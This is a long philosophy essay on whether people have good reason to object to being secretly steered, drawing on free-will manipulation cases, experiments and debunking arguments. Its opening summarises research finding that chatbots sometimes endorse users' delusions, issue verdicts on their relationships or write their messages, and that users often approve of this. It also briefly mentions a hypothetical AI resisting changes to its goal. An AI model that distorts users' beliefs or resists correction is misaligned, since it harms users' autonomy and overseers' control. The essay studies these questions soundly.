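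The researchers usually couldn't see what a user's values were, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A conversation counted if, for instance, the chatbot endorsed a user's delusion, or the user left moral judgements or important personal decisions to it. A small AI model first removed conversations where the issue didn't arise, such as most requests for help with code. A larger one then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

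According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and one in 6,000 to distort their actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (around 8%) than in those about software (below 1%). Some users asked whether they were wrong in an argument and accepted the chatbot's verdict that their partner was toxic. Others appeared to send their partners messages written entirely by the chatbot.

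Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users seemed to have judged or acted against their own values, approval was well below average. Some of these users wrote things like "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent. But when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them, approval stayed above average.

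There is only weak evidence that people approve of this kind of influence at first and regret it later. The researchers didn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. They also identified harmful judgements and actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, so the poor ratings for these conversations aren't surprising. They would have missed any regret that a user felt later and never mentioned to the chatbot.

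The result for false beliefs is more useful because it doesn't depend on users having complained. These users were in something like Beth's position. The influence had changed the beliefs they would have needed to see what was wrong with it, and they kept approving. In the calculation above, this means the chance of approval given bad influence was high, so a thumbs up from one of these users is very weak evidence that the conversation did them good.

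Ruth's case is somewhat different, because she had picked a result for Tom, while the chatbot mostly gave people what they asked for. Anthropic stresses that these users weren't passively manipulated and gave up control voluntarily. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer to others. If so, some people may care less about steering their own lives than philosophers tend to suppose. But asking someone for instructions is different from learning that they have been secretly managing you, and the ratings don't measure how users would feel about that.

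Ratings like these also matter because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. In a further experiment, the researchers wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, then had another model choose among up to 32 replies to each. That model had been trained on human preferences and taught to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its choices didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common, so this kind of training can't be relied on to solve the problem.

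### An argument that the preference is stable

A defender of the preference can turn these worries into an argument. Say that someone *rigs* a person's reflection if they arrange for it to reach a certain conclusion whether or not that conclusion is a good one. The argument then goes:

1. When a person endorses an attitude on reflection, this gives the attitude authority only if nobody rigged the reflection.
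2. So anyone who relies on reflection to decide what to value must want nobody to rig it.
3. So she can't consistently use reflection to reject every preference against manipulation.

In political philosophy, Bernard Williams defended something close to the first premise. Under his critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. For example, if people believe in their rulers' right to rule only because the rulers control the schools, the rulers can't cite that belief as support. They might still have the right to rule, but they would have to show it another way.

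The dean fits this principle well. Ruth has no coercive power over Tom, so we need to extend the principle to cover her. This seems fair, because the reason behind the principle has little to do with coercion. If a power would have produced the acceptance whether or not the power was justified, the acceptance can't help to justify it.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (a different Dworkin from Gerald) reached a similar condition from his theory of what makes a life go well. He thought nothing can make a person's life better unless the person endorses it. Forcing an atheist to pray, for instance, doesn't improve his life if he sees no value in prayer. Making him like prayer wouldn't necessarily help either, because Dworkin required the endorsement to be genuine, and he denied that hypnosis, brainwashing or fear could produce genuine endorsement. He also thought a change doesn't improve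 someone's life if the methods used to bring it about made him less able to reflect on its merits.

Dworkin's condition is more lenient toward Ruth than Williams's. Her first dinners left Tom as able as ever to think about whether teaching was worthwhile, so he can genuinely endorse his career. Even the second round didn't obviously make him worse at thinking. But Ruth used the second round to get Tom to accept what she had done, and under an extended version of Williams's principle, we should discount that acceptance.

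The step from the first premise to the second is fairly safe. If Tom uses reflection to find out what to value, he has reason to care whether someone manipulated it, much as a scientist has reason to care whether someone faked her data.

Suppose Tom decides that he doesn't mind being manipulated about anything, including this decision. He then learns that Ruth manipulated him into it. If he doesn't care, he has stopped relying on reflection to decide what to value. If he does care, he has at least one preference against being manipulated. So someone who continues to rely on reflection can't completely reject the preference against being manipulated.

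### How much does the argument protect?

The argument protects much less than most people want to protect. It gives Tom a reason to object when someone rigs the thinking by which he decides what matters to him, but not when a cafeteria puts the salads at eye level, or even if Ruth had quietly got the law firms to reject him, since he could still have reflected on his values perfectly well. The original dinners are less clear, because they may have changed what he cared about. The argument applies best to the dinners Ruth arranged to cure his resentment, so it counts more clearly against her attempt to make him approve of the scheme than against the scheme itself.

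It also leaves Tom free to reflect properly once and then give up control. Suppose he spends a year thinking without interference and concludes that Ruth understands life better than he does. He can then ask her, without contradicting himself, to make all his decisions from now on and to shape his opinions however she thinks best. His later approval will be worthless as evidence, but he doesn't need it, because nobody rigged the reflection that led to his request.

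Tom has taken a large risk, though. Weimer discusses Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself addicted to heroin to study addiction from the inside. Later, she realises that this is more dangerous than she thought and wants to stop, but she can't. Mele concludes that she isn't autonomous in continuing to have the desire for heroin, even though she was autonomous in developing it. Alice at least knows that she wants to stop, whereas Tom may never find out if he has chosen the wrong person to shape his opinions.

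Philosophers disagree about whether Tom would still be autonomous after giving up control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that a person who lives under severe constraints from others isn't autonomous, however freely she chose to live that way. Others worry that this view would count people as autonomous only if they live in ways that theorists approve of. But even if Tom would lose his autonomy, his decision to give up control could still be consistent. Most people who expect to keep learning have a good reason to keep the ability to change their minds. Someone who is very sure of Ruth, or very tired of making decisions, might not find that reason strong enough.

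Enoch objects to a related kind of argument, made by Korsgaard and others, that certain standards bind all of us because we can't be agents without them. He asks why we should care about being agents. Even if nobody can play chess without trying to checkmate the other player, a person still needs a reason to play chess rather than a similar game without that aim. Likewise, she might be content to be a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks whatever is supposed to be essential to agency. Applied here, the objection is that someone who lives by habit and mood, and never looks to reflection for guidance, has no need to keep her reflection free of manipulation.

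The usual reply is that she can't avoid reflecting, because asking why she should reflect is already reflecting. Enoch answers that being unable to stop playing a game doesn't give anyone a reason to care about winning it. He seems right, so the argument can't show that everybody ought to have the preference. But it can still apply to Tom, because he asked whether he would mind being steered if he thought it through properly, and so has already decided to rely on reflection, at least for this question.

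A more serious problem for the defender is that the preference may be only instrumental. A shopkeeper wants nobody to tamper with her scales because she wants to know what things weigh. If someone broke in and made the scales more accurate, she could object to the break-in but would have little to complain about in the change itself. Similarly, suppose Ruth secretly puts something in Tom's coffee that makes him less defensive and better at weighing evidence, without favouring any particular conclusion. She hasn't rigged his reflection, so the argument gives him no objection to what she did. Or suppose she somehow knows what he would conclude after a year of excellent reflection and implants that conclusion to save him the year. He can't check that she got it right, but if she did, he has everything he wanted reflection for.

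*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* suggests why Tom might still object. The essay compares people with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The AI would resist anyone who tried to change its goal, but only because fewer paperclips would then be made. It already knows what it wants and has no interest in learning about itself. People often don't know what they want in the long run, and when they call manipulation bad, they are partly expressing a preference about how they find out, though that preference is hard to define.

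If Tom prefers not to be steered by others, he won't be satisfied with the right conclusion if Ruth put it in his head, because he wanted to work it out himself. He would then value unrigged reflection for its own sake. But the argument can't show that he should, because someone who values reflection only as a way to get the right answer can accept all the argument's premises.

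## Why object to steering by agents and not to shaping by nature?

Suppose nobody had arranged any dinners. A pipe burst above Tom's room in his last year at university, and the only other room he could find was in a house with three teachers who loved their work. His friends in law were busy that year. He mostly thought about his future at weekends, when he was rested and cheerful. He chose teaching, and ten years later he is happy in it. Tom would tell this story at parties and wouldn't resent what happened.

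Yet the pipe affected him much as Ruth did. He met the same sort of people in the same sort of mood and ended up in the same classroom. Luck also goes much deeper than one year's lodgings. Tom got his patience from his genes and his wariness from life with his father, and he chose neither. A critic can turn this into an argument:

1. Genes, upbringing and chance gave Tom his values without his consent.
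2. He doesn't object to this as he objects to Ruth's dinners.
3. There is no difference between the two that matters.
4. So, on reflection, he should either object to nature as well or stop objecting to Ruth.

Resentment only makes sense towards someone who could have behaved better, which explains why Tom isn't angry with the pipe. But he could still mind what it did, as people mind rain without resenting it. We can therefore compare two lives. In S, someone steers him, and in N, the pipe and a busy year have the same effect. Because Ruth's friendship with Tom could affect his preference, we can replace her with a stranger whom he never meets and who wants nothing from him. If Tom still prefers N to S, he minds something about steering that is missing when chance has the same effect, and the critic wants to know what it is.

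Tom can't easily answer the critic by objecting to nature too. A preference needs an alternative, and every life he could have had includes some genes and some upbringing. He may wish he had turned out differently, but he can't prefer an unshaped life, because without any shaping he wouldn't exist. He could easily have had a life without the stranger's dinners, though. This difference doesn't defeat the critic, since people can reasonably mind things they can't avoid, such as dying. But it means that the argument mostly gives Tom a reason to stop objecting to steering, rather than to start objecting to nature.

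### Professor Plum and the goddess

Philosophers developed arguments like this one to find out whether people could be responsible for their actions if determinism were true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think they could. Derk Pereboom argues that they couldn't, using four stories about a Professor Plum who murders Ms White for selfish reasons. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, restates them roughly as follows:

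1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish and ensures that he decides to kill White, which he wouldn't otherwise have done.
2. Neuroscientists create Plum and programme him to reason selfishly much of the time, but never interfere with him directly.
3. Plum's family and community train him rigorously to reason in the same way.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

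Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions in all four stories. He acts from his own character, wants to be moved by the desires that move him, and can recognise moral reasons and control himself accordingly. Most people still don't hold him responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring stories differ in a way that matters, so the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. He thinks the best explanation for this in every case is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. He also denies that it matters whether those factors include other agents. Plum would be no more responsible if a machine formed by chance did what the neuroscientists do.

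In Pereboom's 2001 version, the neuroscientists produced all of Plum's mental states from moment to moment. Critics objected that this Plum wasn't really an agent. According to Mickelson (2017), in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, Pereboom suggested that the argument could start with the case of the programmed Plum if the case of the directly controlled Plum was a problem.

Alfred Mele's zygote case involves only one manipulator and one intervention. Diana, a goddess who knows the laws of nature and the complete state of her deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She creates a zygote in a woman, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Bernie is exactly like Ernie from conception on, but his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people think Ernie is less responsible than Bernie for what he does, or not responsible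 at all.

These cases need some changes before they can test a preference. One is that determinism no longer matters. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a kind woman who wakes up with a killer's values after someone manipulates her. Until the last moment, it is open whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or pass out. She still seems to be a victim, and Tom's complaint about the stranger doesn't depend on determinism either.

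We also have to ask a different question about these cases, because someone can be fully responsible for what she does and still have good reason to wish that nobody had manipulated her. John Martin Fischer suggests that our reactions to the cases track the victim's autonomy, which he doesn't consider necessary for responsibility. If he is right, the cases may be better evidence about Tom than about free will.

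Finally, the example should not involve murder, because anyone would object to being made to kill. If the neuroscientists used the button to make Plum give a tenth of his salary to a children's hospital instead, any objection he had would have to be to being steered.

### Starting from ordinary life

Michael McKenna agrees with Pereboom that the stories are alike but starts from the ordinary one. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum is responsible, so she should remain undecided about him. If no step between the stories makes a difference, she should also be undecided about the Plum with the button. In support, McKenna notes that new parents and religious converts sometimes report changes in their values that they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we still treat them as responsible. He adds that our intuitions developed in ordinary life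 and may be unreliable about neuroscientists who alter brains.

The critic can use the same method on Tom, arguing that since he is content with the pipe and nothing relevant changes when a stranger replaces it, he should be content with the stranger too.

But this method works best when someone is much less certain about one end of the series than the other, and Tom is sure both that he doesn't mind the pipe and that he does mind the stranger. If he can't keep both reactions while accepting that the cases are alike, he could just as well decide that they aren't alike. McKenna's warning about strange cases doesn't help the critic much either, because a dinner invitation isn't strange.

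His example of new parents can also support Tom. A woman may be delighted at how much having a baby changed her, but she would probably feel differently if she learned that her mother had secretly given her a drug to cause the same change. She could approve of the result and still feel differently, though this doesn't show that she would be right to.

### Somebody's plan

Some philosophers think manipulation matters because the victim carries out another agent's plan. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) compares several versions of this view. Robyn Repko Waller says that a person deserves less praise or blame for an action if someone else effectively intended her to do it and intervened to bring it about, unless she deliberately got them to form that intention. Eric Barnes thinks a person is fully free only if there is some nearby possibility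 in which she does something her community hasn't communicated to her, and he counts Diana as part of Ernie's community. Marcela Herdova thinks the problem is that Ernie is Diana's tool. The signs she lists are that Diana secretly made sure Ernie would act as he did, had a stake in it, and could have had him do something else if she had wanted to, while he had no such influence over her.

The standard objection to these views is the case of Natalie, who starts out as gentle as Beth was before the psychologists gave Beth Chuck's values. An electromagnetic storm over Natalie's house changes her in the same way while she sleeps. She wakes up, thinks about whether to kill her neighbour, and does so. Most people who excuse Beth want to excuse Natalie too. But on these views Natalie is as responsible as any other murderer, because nobody else intended her to change or to kill. Some defenders of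 the views accept this conclusion.

This looks like a serious weakness in an account of responsibility, but it is less serious in an account of Tom's preference. He wanted to know why he minds the stranger's influence and not the pipe's, and these views give him an answer. The answer also seems to get some subtler cases right. Suppose the stranger had arranged the dinners for his own nephew, who fell ill, and Tom went only because there was a spare chair. The teachers would have had the same effect on Tom, but he would probably consider it luck, like the pipe.

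De Marco and Cyr give a similar case with a different result. Psychologists who want to turn a woman called Hallie into a murderer have the wrong address, so they operate on gentle Sally instead, and Sally kills her neighbour. Nobody had a plan for Sally, but she has serious grounds for complaint, and it would be no comfort to her that they had meant to operate on somebody else. So there seem to be at least two things to object to: having someone else's plan for you carried out, and having your mind overridden, which can happen without any plan for you.

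Waller's view also covers too much if we use it to explain what Tom objects to. Suppose a friend suggests a chocolate bar because Carl has been cranky, and Carl eats it. On her view, he is slightly less to blame than if he had thought of it himself. De Marco and Cyr point out that her conditions can't distinguish Carl from Ernie. People don't mind suggestions like that, so the objection can't be to all intended influence.

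### An overridden mind

Other philosophers, including Mele, focus instead on bypassing, which distinguished Beth from Tom. A storm can bypass a person's control over her values just as a surgeon can, so these views treat Natalie and Beth alike. Ernie's case is harder to explain this way because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. Fischer accepts that someone designed in this way can be responsible. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom explains that Fischer thinks Plum is responsible if the neuroscientists only set him up at the beginning of his life, but not if they manipulate him directly.

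Bypassing a person's control can't be enough to remove responsibility, because it probably happens to everyone. Mele imagines that Carl has given up snacks for six months but still feels a few urges a day, all of them resistible. A manipulator then starts flashing subliminal messages that give him one extra urge a day, and he gives in to about one in twenty of these. It would be odd to blame him for the snacks he eats after ordinary urges and excuse the others. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco 2022) sets out Mele's proposal for a much stricter condition. It excuses someone if her long-standing values, for which she was responsible, ruled out even wanting to do what she did, and a recent change that bypassed her control then suddenly transformed those values without her consent. The change must also have left nothing of her old self that could have led her to act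 otherwise.

Xiaofei Liu argues that natural cases favour the manipulator-focused views instead. In his example, random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed give Plum his character as he grows up and prompt many of his thoughts, but he reasons like anyone else. Liu sees no important difference between this Plum and an ordinary person in a deterministic world, so he holds Plum responsible. De Marco replies that the example lacks necessary detail. If the signals abruptly replaced values that would have ruled out murder, Mele's condition excuses Plum. We can accept this without excusing everyone else, since most people's values don't change like that.

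This seems right, so part of the critic's argument succeeds. Someone who objects to having her mind overridden ought to object when a natural event does it, and people generally do. They dread a stroke or dementia that would leave them cruel or indifferent to their families, and it doesn't comfort them that no one would have intended it. A reflective person could easily keep this preference. But it isn't a preference against being steered by *others*, and it doesn't cover the stranger's dinners, which bypassed Tom's judgement no more than Ruth's dinners did.

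Buckareff argues that direct manipulation does even more damage than this. He starts from the problem of what makes an action intentional. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the movement, but in the wrong way, so he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this causal deviance, and it can also involve another person. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads someone's intentions and then decides to produce the exact nerve impulses that will carry them out, so that whether the person's body moves as intended depends on the neurophysiologist's decision.

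According to Buckareff, when the neuroscientists press the button, Plum sets out to decide but never does. They detect his intention to make up his mind and guide the process to the conclusion they picked. A brain implant that replaced damaged tissue would be different, because it would work as part of Plum and wouldn't direct him to a conclusion chosen in advance. Pereboom's first story, with the neuroscientists, therefore differs from his last, in which Plum lives an ordinary deterministic life and guides his own deliberation to the end.

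Critics may reply that Plum still weighs reasons after the button is pressed and would still respond to new ones, which looks much like deciding. Even if the account works, it isn't clear that whatever takes control has to be an agent. Buckareff requires the person herself to guide the process, and Plum wouldn't be guiding it either if a chance-built machine took control of his deliberation halfway through. So an accident could arguably do the same damage as the neuroscientists. Buckareff also limits his argument to direct manipulation, so it doesn't cover Tom, who chose teaching intentionally and whose deliberation nobody took over.

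### A steerer who would have tried again

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias distinguish the stranger from the pipe in a way that doesn't depend on anyone interfering with Tom's brain. They say the source of an action is whichever earlier cause has the strongest hold on it. As De Marco and Cyr explain, one cause has a stronger hold than another if changing it predicts changes in the action more widely while the circumstances stay the same, and if it goes on predicting the action through a wider range of changes in those circumstances.

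In one version of the zygote case, Ernie decides to steal a wallet and does. With the zygote Diana actually made, a text from his sister at that moment saying she had landed on Mars would have made him so proud that he forgot about the wallet, despite his decision. But Diana would have foreseen the text and made the zygote slightly differently, so that he still stole the wallet. Her decision would lead to the theft in more circumstances than his would, so she is its source. No one designed Bernie's zygote, and nothing in the distant past would have been different to keep him stealing, so his own decision is the source of what he does.

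Tom's two lives differ in the same way. If the teachers in the house had been dull, he would probably have become a lawyer in the life without the stranger. In the other life, the stranger would have found livelier teachers. Tom's doubts about teaching would then give the stranger a reason to try harder, as well as giving Tom a reason to do something else.

Gideon Yaffe made a similar point earlier. He compared two boys who end up equally confined and docile, one because someone kept him in a dark room from infancy to make him docile, the other through misfortune. If the unlucky boy had begun to turn out differently, no one would have stopped him, whereas the other boy's captor would have brought him back into line. Yaffe concludes that fewer lives are open to the captive, although both boys turn out the same.

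This difference is more than a feeling because, like the difference between Helper B and Helper C, it concerns whether the outcome depends on Tom. He could still care about it after much calm thought. It also matters in practice. If Tom realises that his lodgings gave him a lopsided picture of the two professions, he can spend a week in a law office. A steerer might anticipate this and choose which office he visits.

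Deery and Nahmias later argued that Diana is impossible. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, they imagine someone who lines up 5,000 dominoes so that the last will switch on a sign at midnight, 500 seconds after the first one falls. As she tips the first domino, a solar flare leaves the sun, and its radiation disables the switch just before the sign would light. She couldn't have known about the flare, because nothing travels faster than light. In a universe like ours, even a being with all the information that could have reached her couldn't be certain what Ernie would do in thirty years. This may be a good reply to Pereboom, but it makes little difference to Tom, because a steerer who stays around and corrects his mistakes doesn't need certainty.

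People can't be objecting only to the strength of someone's hold on the outcome, though. De Marco and Cyr describe a novice neurosurgeon who, by pure luck, turns the gentle Nelida into a murderer on his first attempt. If anything had been slightly different, he would have failed, as he does with all his later patients. Nelida's decision to kill therefore has a stronger hold on the killing than his decision to operate, so Deery and Nahmias's view doesn't excuse her. But she still has good reason to object to the operation. The objection to having one's mind overridden covers her case, since the surgery transformed her values overnight.

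The case is harder when the steerer barely tried. Suppose the stranger arranged one dinner, died that night, and happened to succeed. He had no more control over Tom's career than the pipe did. If Tom would still rather have been influenced by the pipe, his only remaining objection is that somebody chose the result.

### Do people treat agents and accidents differently?

People treat agents and chance differently when money is at stake. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004), Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser offered people a choice between a sure $10 each for themselves and a stranger, and a gamble. If the gamble went well, both would get $15. If it went badly, the chooser would get $8 and the stranger $22. In one version the stranger decided the result, and in another a random draw did, with the same payments. Choosers stated the lowest chance of the good result at which they would take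 the gamble, and took it only if the real chance was at least that high. Someone who cared only about her own expected winnings would accept any chance *p* for which 8 + 7*p* is at least 10, which means a chance of about 29% or more.

On average, people asked for about a one-in-three chance when the draw decided and a little over one in two when the stranger decided. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the difference betrayal aversion, because people seem to count a loss as worse when somebody chose to inflict it. They and their colleagues later found betrayal aversion in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman.

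Other researchers have questioned the result. Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found that people could be more willing to trust a stranger than to take a lottery with the same odds, perhaps because refusing to trust someone feels insulting. The method is also unfamiliar, so a person who expects strangers to be selfish may name a high figure out of pessimism, although her guess about the odds shouldn't affect her answer. Even if betrayal aversion is real, it concerns people who lose money while somebody else gains by it, whereas Tom gained and the stranger wanted nothing from him.

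Studies of manipulation are closer to his case, though they are about freedom and blame. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Chandra Sripada tested two explanations of why people consider victims of indoctrination unfree. People might be responding to the victim's lack of ultimate control over her actions, which would support incompatibilism, or to the damage manipulation does to her mind, which wouldn't. He concluded that they were responding mostly to the damage, and in particular that they thought the victim was acting against her deeper self. Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, ran further studies and found instead that most of the effect came from the thought that factors outside the victim's control ultimately explained her actions.

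Murray and Lombrozo (2017) reported seven experiments in which people reduced a manipulated person's responsibility most when the manipulation bypassed her own mental states. Some of their stories compare a deliberate manipulator with an accident. In one, someone drugs a businessman so that he desperately wants to kill, and he kills someone. In the other, a nut falls into a businessman's coffee, and he overturns the table to avoid being scalded and kills the man in front of him. People judged the two businessmen differently, but De Marco and Cyr point out that the drug also changed the first man's mind far more than the nut changed the second's. They also mention a study by Phillips and Shaw that found a small difference in blame between manipulated people who did what the manipulator intended and those who did something he hadn't intended.

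People seem to react to somebody's plan as well as to the damage, but the size of their reaction to the plan is uncertain. None of these studies asked participants to think about that reaction for a month and then say whether they still agreed with it.

### What if somebody merely picked the result?

The remaining case is the stranger who arranged one dinner and died. The critic can say that Tom's remaining objection is just the hurt of discovering a plan. Tom can answer that N and S differ, since in one of them somebody chose his career for him. But this answer is rather weak, because a man who objected only to red-haired steerers could also point to a real difference.

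*Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism* (2022) contrasts determinism, which affects everyone, with manipulation cases that have only one victim. But being singled out can't be the main thing Tom minds about being steered, because if everyone at his university had a stranger steering them, that would be worse, if anything.

A better answer is that Tom's objection fits with other things he cares about, in a way that an objection to red hair wouldn't. Suppose a chess player learns that she won the local championship only because her opponent had a headache. She is a bit disappointed. Then she learns that he had no headache and let her win because he thought it would be good for her. Her moves were the same and his were just as bad, but it wasn't really a match, because he had already decided that she would win whatever she did. She could think about this for years and still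 prefer that she had won because of a headache.

Tom can say something similar if he thinks of his career as something he works out among people who are working out their own. Luck and other people's opinions are part of that, but he doesn't expect anyone to decide the answer for him and quietly bring it about. This gives him a reason, independent of anger, to prefer the pipe to the stranger. It won't persuade someone who sees a career only as a way to be happy and useful. She can treat the stranger as one more piece of luck, and neither she nor Tom is being inconsistent.

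This also helps Tom answer the critic about his upbringing, which the critic counted as part of nature even though somebody planned much of it. Tom minds that his father chose his school subjects and his friends, and would have kept choosing them however much Tom protested. Tom also got his accent and his love of trains from his father, but he has never resented him for those.

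## Is the preference a bias or an evolved reflex?

Tom has found a reason to mind the stranger's plan but not the burst pipe. A critic may reply that people easily find reasons for feelings they would have had anyway. Perhaps Tom minds because of what happened to his distant ancestors, a quirk of human psychology, or a mistaken idea of what a person is. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meant to weaken an attitude by showing that its cause has nothing to do with whether it is justified.

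### Selfish steerers

One reader of *Free to Optimize* thought people evolved to resist control. The reader argued that most of the agents who could steer our ancestors were "selfish entities" with their own aims, so we descend mostly from people who resisted them.

This could explain why Tom resents even a kind friend. A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* adds that our ability to recognise other agents is part of how we watch for threats, so it evolved to miss very few of them, even though this causes some false alarms. Suppose that giving in to an exploiter did 20 times as much harm as refusing a kind helper, and that our ancestors couldn't tell the two apart. If a proportion *p* of steerers were exploiters, our ancestors did better to refuse everyone whenever 20*p* was greater than 1 − *p*, or *p* was above 1/21 (about 5%).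 Natural selection could then have made people resent steering even if more than nine in ten steerers meant well, and Tom's resentment of Ruth would be a false alarm.

An evolutionary origin for the preference is plausible, but nobody in the discussion offers much evidence for it. Yudkowsky mentions reading that animals, other things being equal, would rather reward themselves than have a caretaker reward them. If that is true, the tendency may be older than humanity. But the text he read credited this to the Premack principle, which turned out to be about something else, and he didn't know whether the result was real.

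The evolutionary explanation also leaves out parents. Much of the steering a child receives comes from relatives who want him to survive, and a child who resisted all of it would soon come to harm, for example by eating poisonous berries. Evolution may well have made people wary of being steered by some people and very willing to follow others.

### What an origin can show

Even if the story is true, it isn't obvious that Tom should care. The best-known argument on this subject is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). A realist about value, in her sense, believes that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, mostly indirectly, by giving our ancestors basic tendencies on which we later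 built our considered judgements. If we had evolved more like social insects, for example, we might care overwhelmingly about the community and hardly at all about our own survival, and we presumably wouldn't mind being steered for the community's good.

Realists then have to explain how natural selection is related to the independent truths about value they believe in. If the two are unrelated, Street says, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides take the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Realists could answer that people who grasped these truths survived more often. But this is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Certain judgements led our ancestors to behave in ways that left them more descendants, whether or not the judgements were true, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

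Street challenges the idea that reflection can correct our values. She argues that we can only assess some values by relying on others, which have the same origin, and compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. If she is right, a realist faces a problem with every test of reflection Tom has tried, not only with his preference.

But Tom needn't be a realist. When he says that he would rather not be steered, he may be telling us what he wants, in which case there was no independent truth that evolution could have led him to miss. Street thinks that antirealists, who believe that value depends on our attitudes, can accept the evolutionary story without becoming sceptics. On one view she mentions, people have a reason to do something if they would judge in reflective equilibrium that they do. Whether Tom's preference gives him a reason would then depend on how well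 it fits his other values once he has thought it over. Learning how the preference evolved wouldn't by itself require him to give it up, just as people who learn that a taste for sugar kept their ancestors alive don't have to stop enjoying cake.

She should stop treating her sweet tooth as a guide to nutrition, though, and Tom should be equally careful. If he resents Ruth partly because he suspects she must have been up to something, the evolutionary story gives him a good reason to distrust that suspicion. He also has a problem if he thinks it is an independent fact that Ruth wronged him. He could turn to *Darwin and moral realism*, which replies to Street that, for a given normative claim, realists can accept one side of her dilemma if the claim is true and the other side if it is false. The dilemma would then add nothing to the doubts that realists already had, but many philosophers remain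 unpersuaded by this reply.

The critic probably wants Tom to ignore the steering and judge Ruth by how happy she made him. But evolution also explains why people want to be happy and hate pain, and Street explicitly applies her argument to the badness of pain. So the critic can't use evolution to discredit Tom's preference without also discrediting happiness as a standard. He needs an objection that applies to this preference in particular.

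### The record that didn't arrive

Psychologists offer one possible explanation for the preference, called reactance. Jack Brehm, who proposed the theory in 1966, thought that threatening people's freedom to choose an option makes that option more attractive to them. In an early experiment, he and his colleagues asked students to rate some records and told them they could later choose one to keep. Some students then learned that the record they had ranked third hadn't arrived. They rated it more highly than before, although the music was the same.

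Reactance could easily explain Tom's mood on the evening Ruth confessed. If it does, law should suddenly look more appealing to him, even though he knows he would have hated it. He may wonder about the cases he would have won.

Reactance is less good at explaining an objection that lasts. It is an urge to regain a freedom, and Tom can't regain the choice he made ten years ago. If he still minds once law no longer appeals to him, and minds just as much when he hears that somebody did the same to a stranger, he probably has a more general objection. Reactance also requires people to notice a threat to their freedom. Somebody who says in advance that she wouldn't want a friend to steer her, even if she never found out, isn't reacting to an actual loss of freedom. She might still be reacting to the one she has just imagined, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

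### Plugged in all along

Another candidate is status quo bias, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define as an inappropriate preference for things to remain the same. Philosophers have studied it most closely in connection with Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about an experience machine. The machine could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing they were real. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and many philosophers concluded that people care about more than their experiences. Tom needs this conclusion because if only experiences matter, he can't object to secret steering that improves them.

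Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up and tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should say yes.

De Brigard gave students different versions of this scenario. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, only 3 of 24 chose to leave the machine. When he told them they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, about half chose to leave. When he said only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 59% chose to stay. The philosopher Basil Smith later tried a similar version on a more varied group in two countries, and 71% chose to stay.

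By comparison, Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, found that 66 out of 79 students preferred reality in Nozick's original case. He warns against reading too much into the contrast with De Brigard's prisoner case, because the participants and conditions differed. So in August 2012 he tested a series of his own cases on four classes of first-year students, two in marketing and two in philosophy, with each student answering one version. Removing distractions, such as worries about what life in the machine would be like, reduced support for reality by about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger called Boris instead of the student himself reduced it by another 12. Weijers then added that Boris had already spent half his life in the machine without knowing it, so neither choice would preserve the status quo. Support for reality fell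 by another 12 points, to a little under half.

Weijers concludes that the final version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. Weijers's earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's machine.

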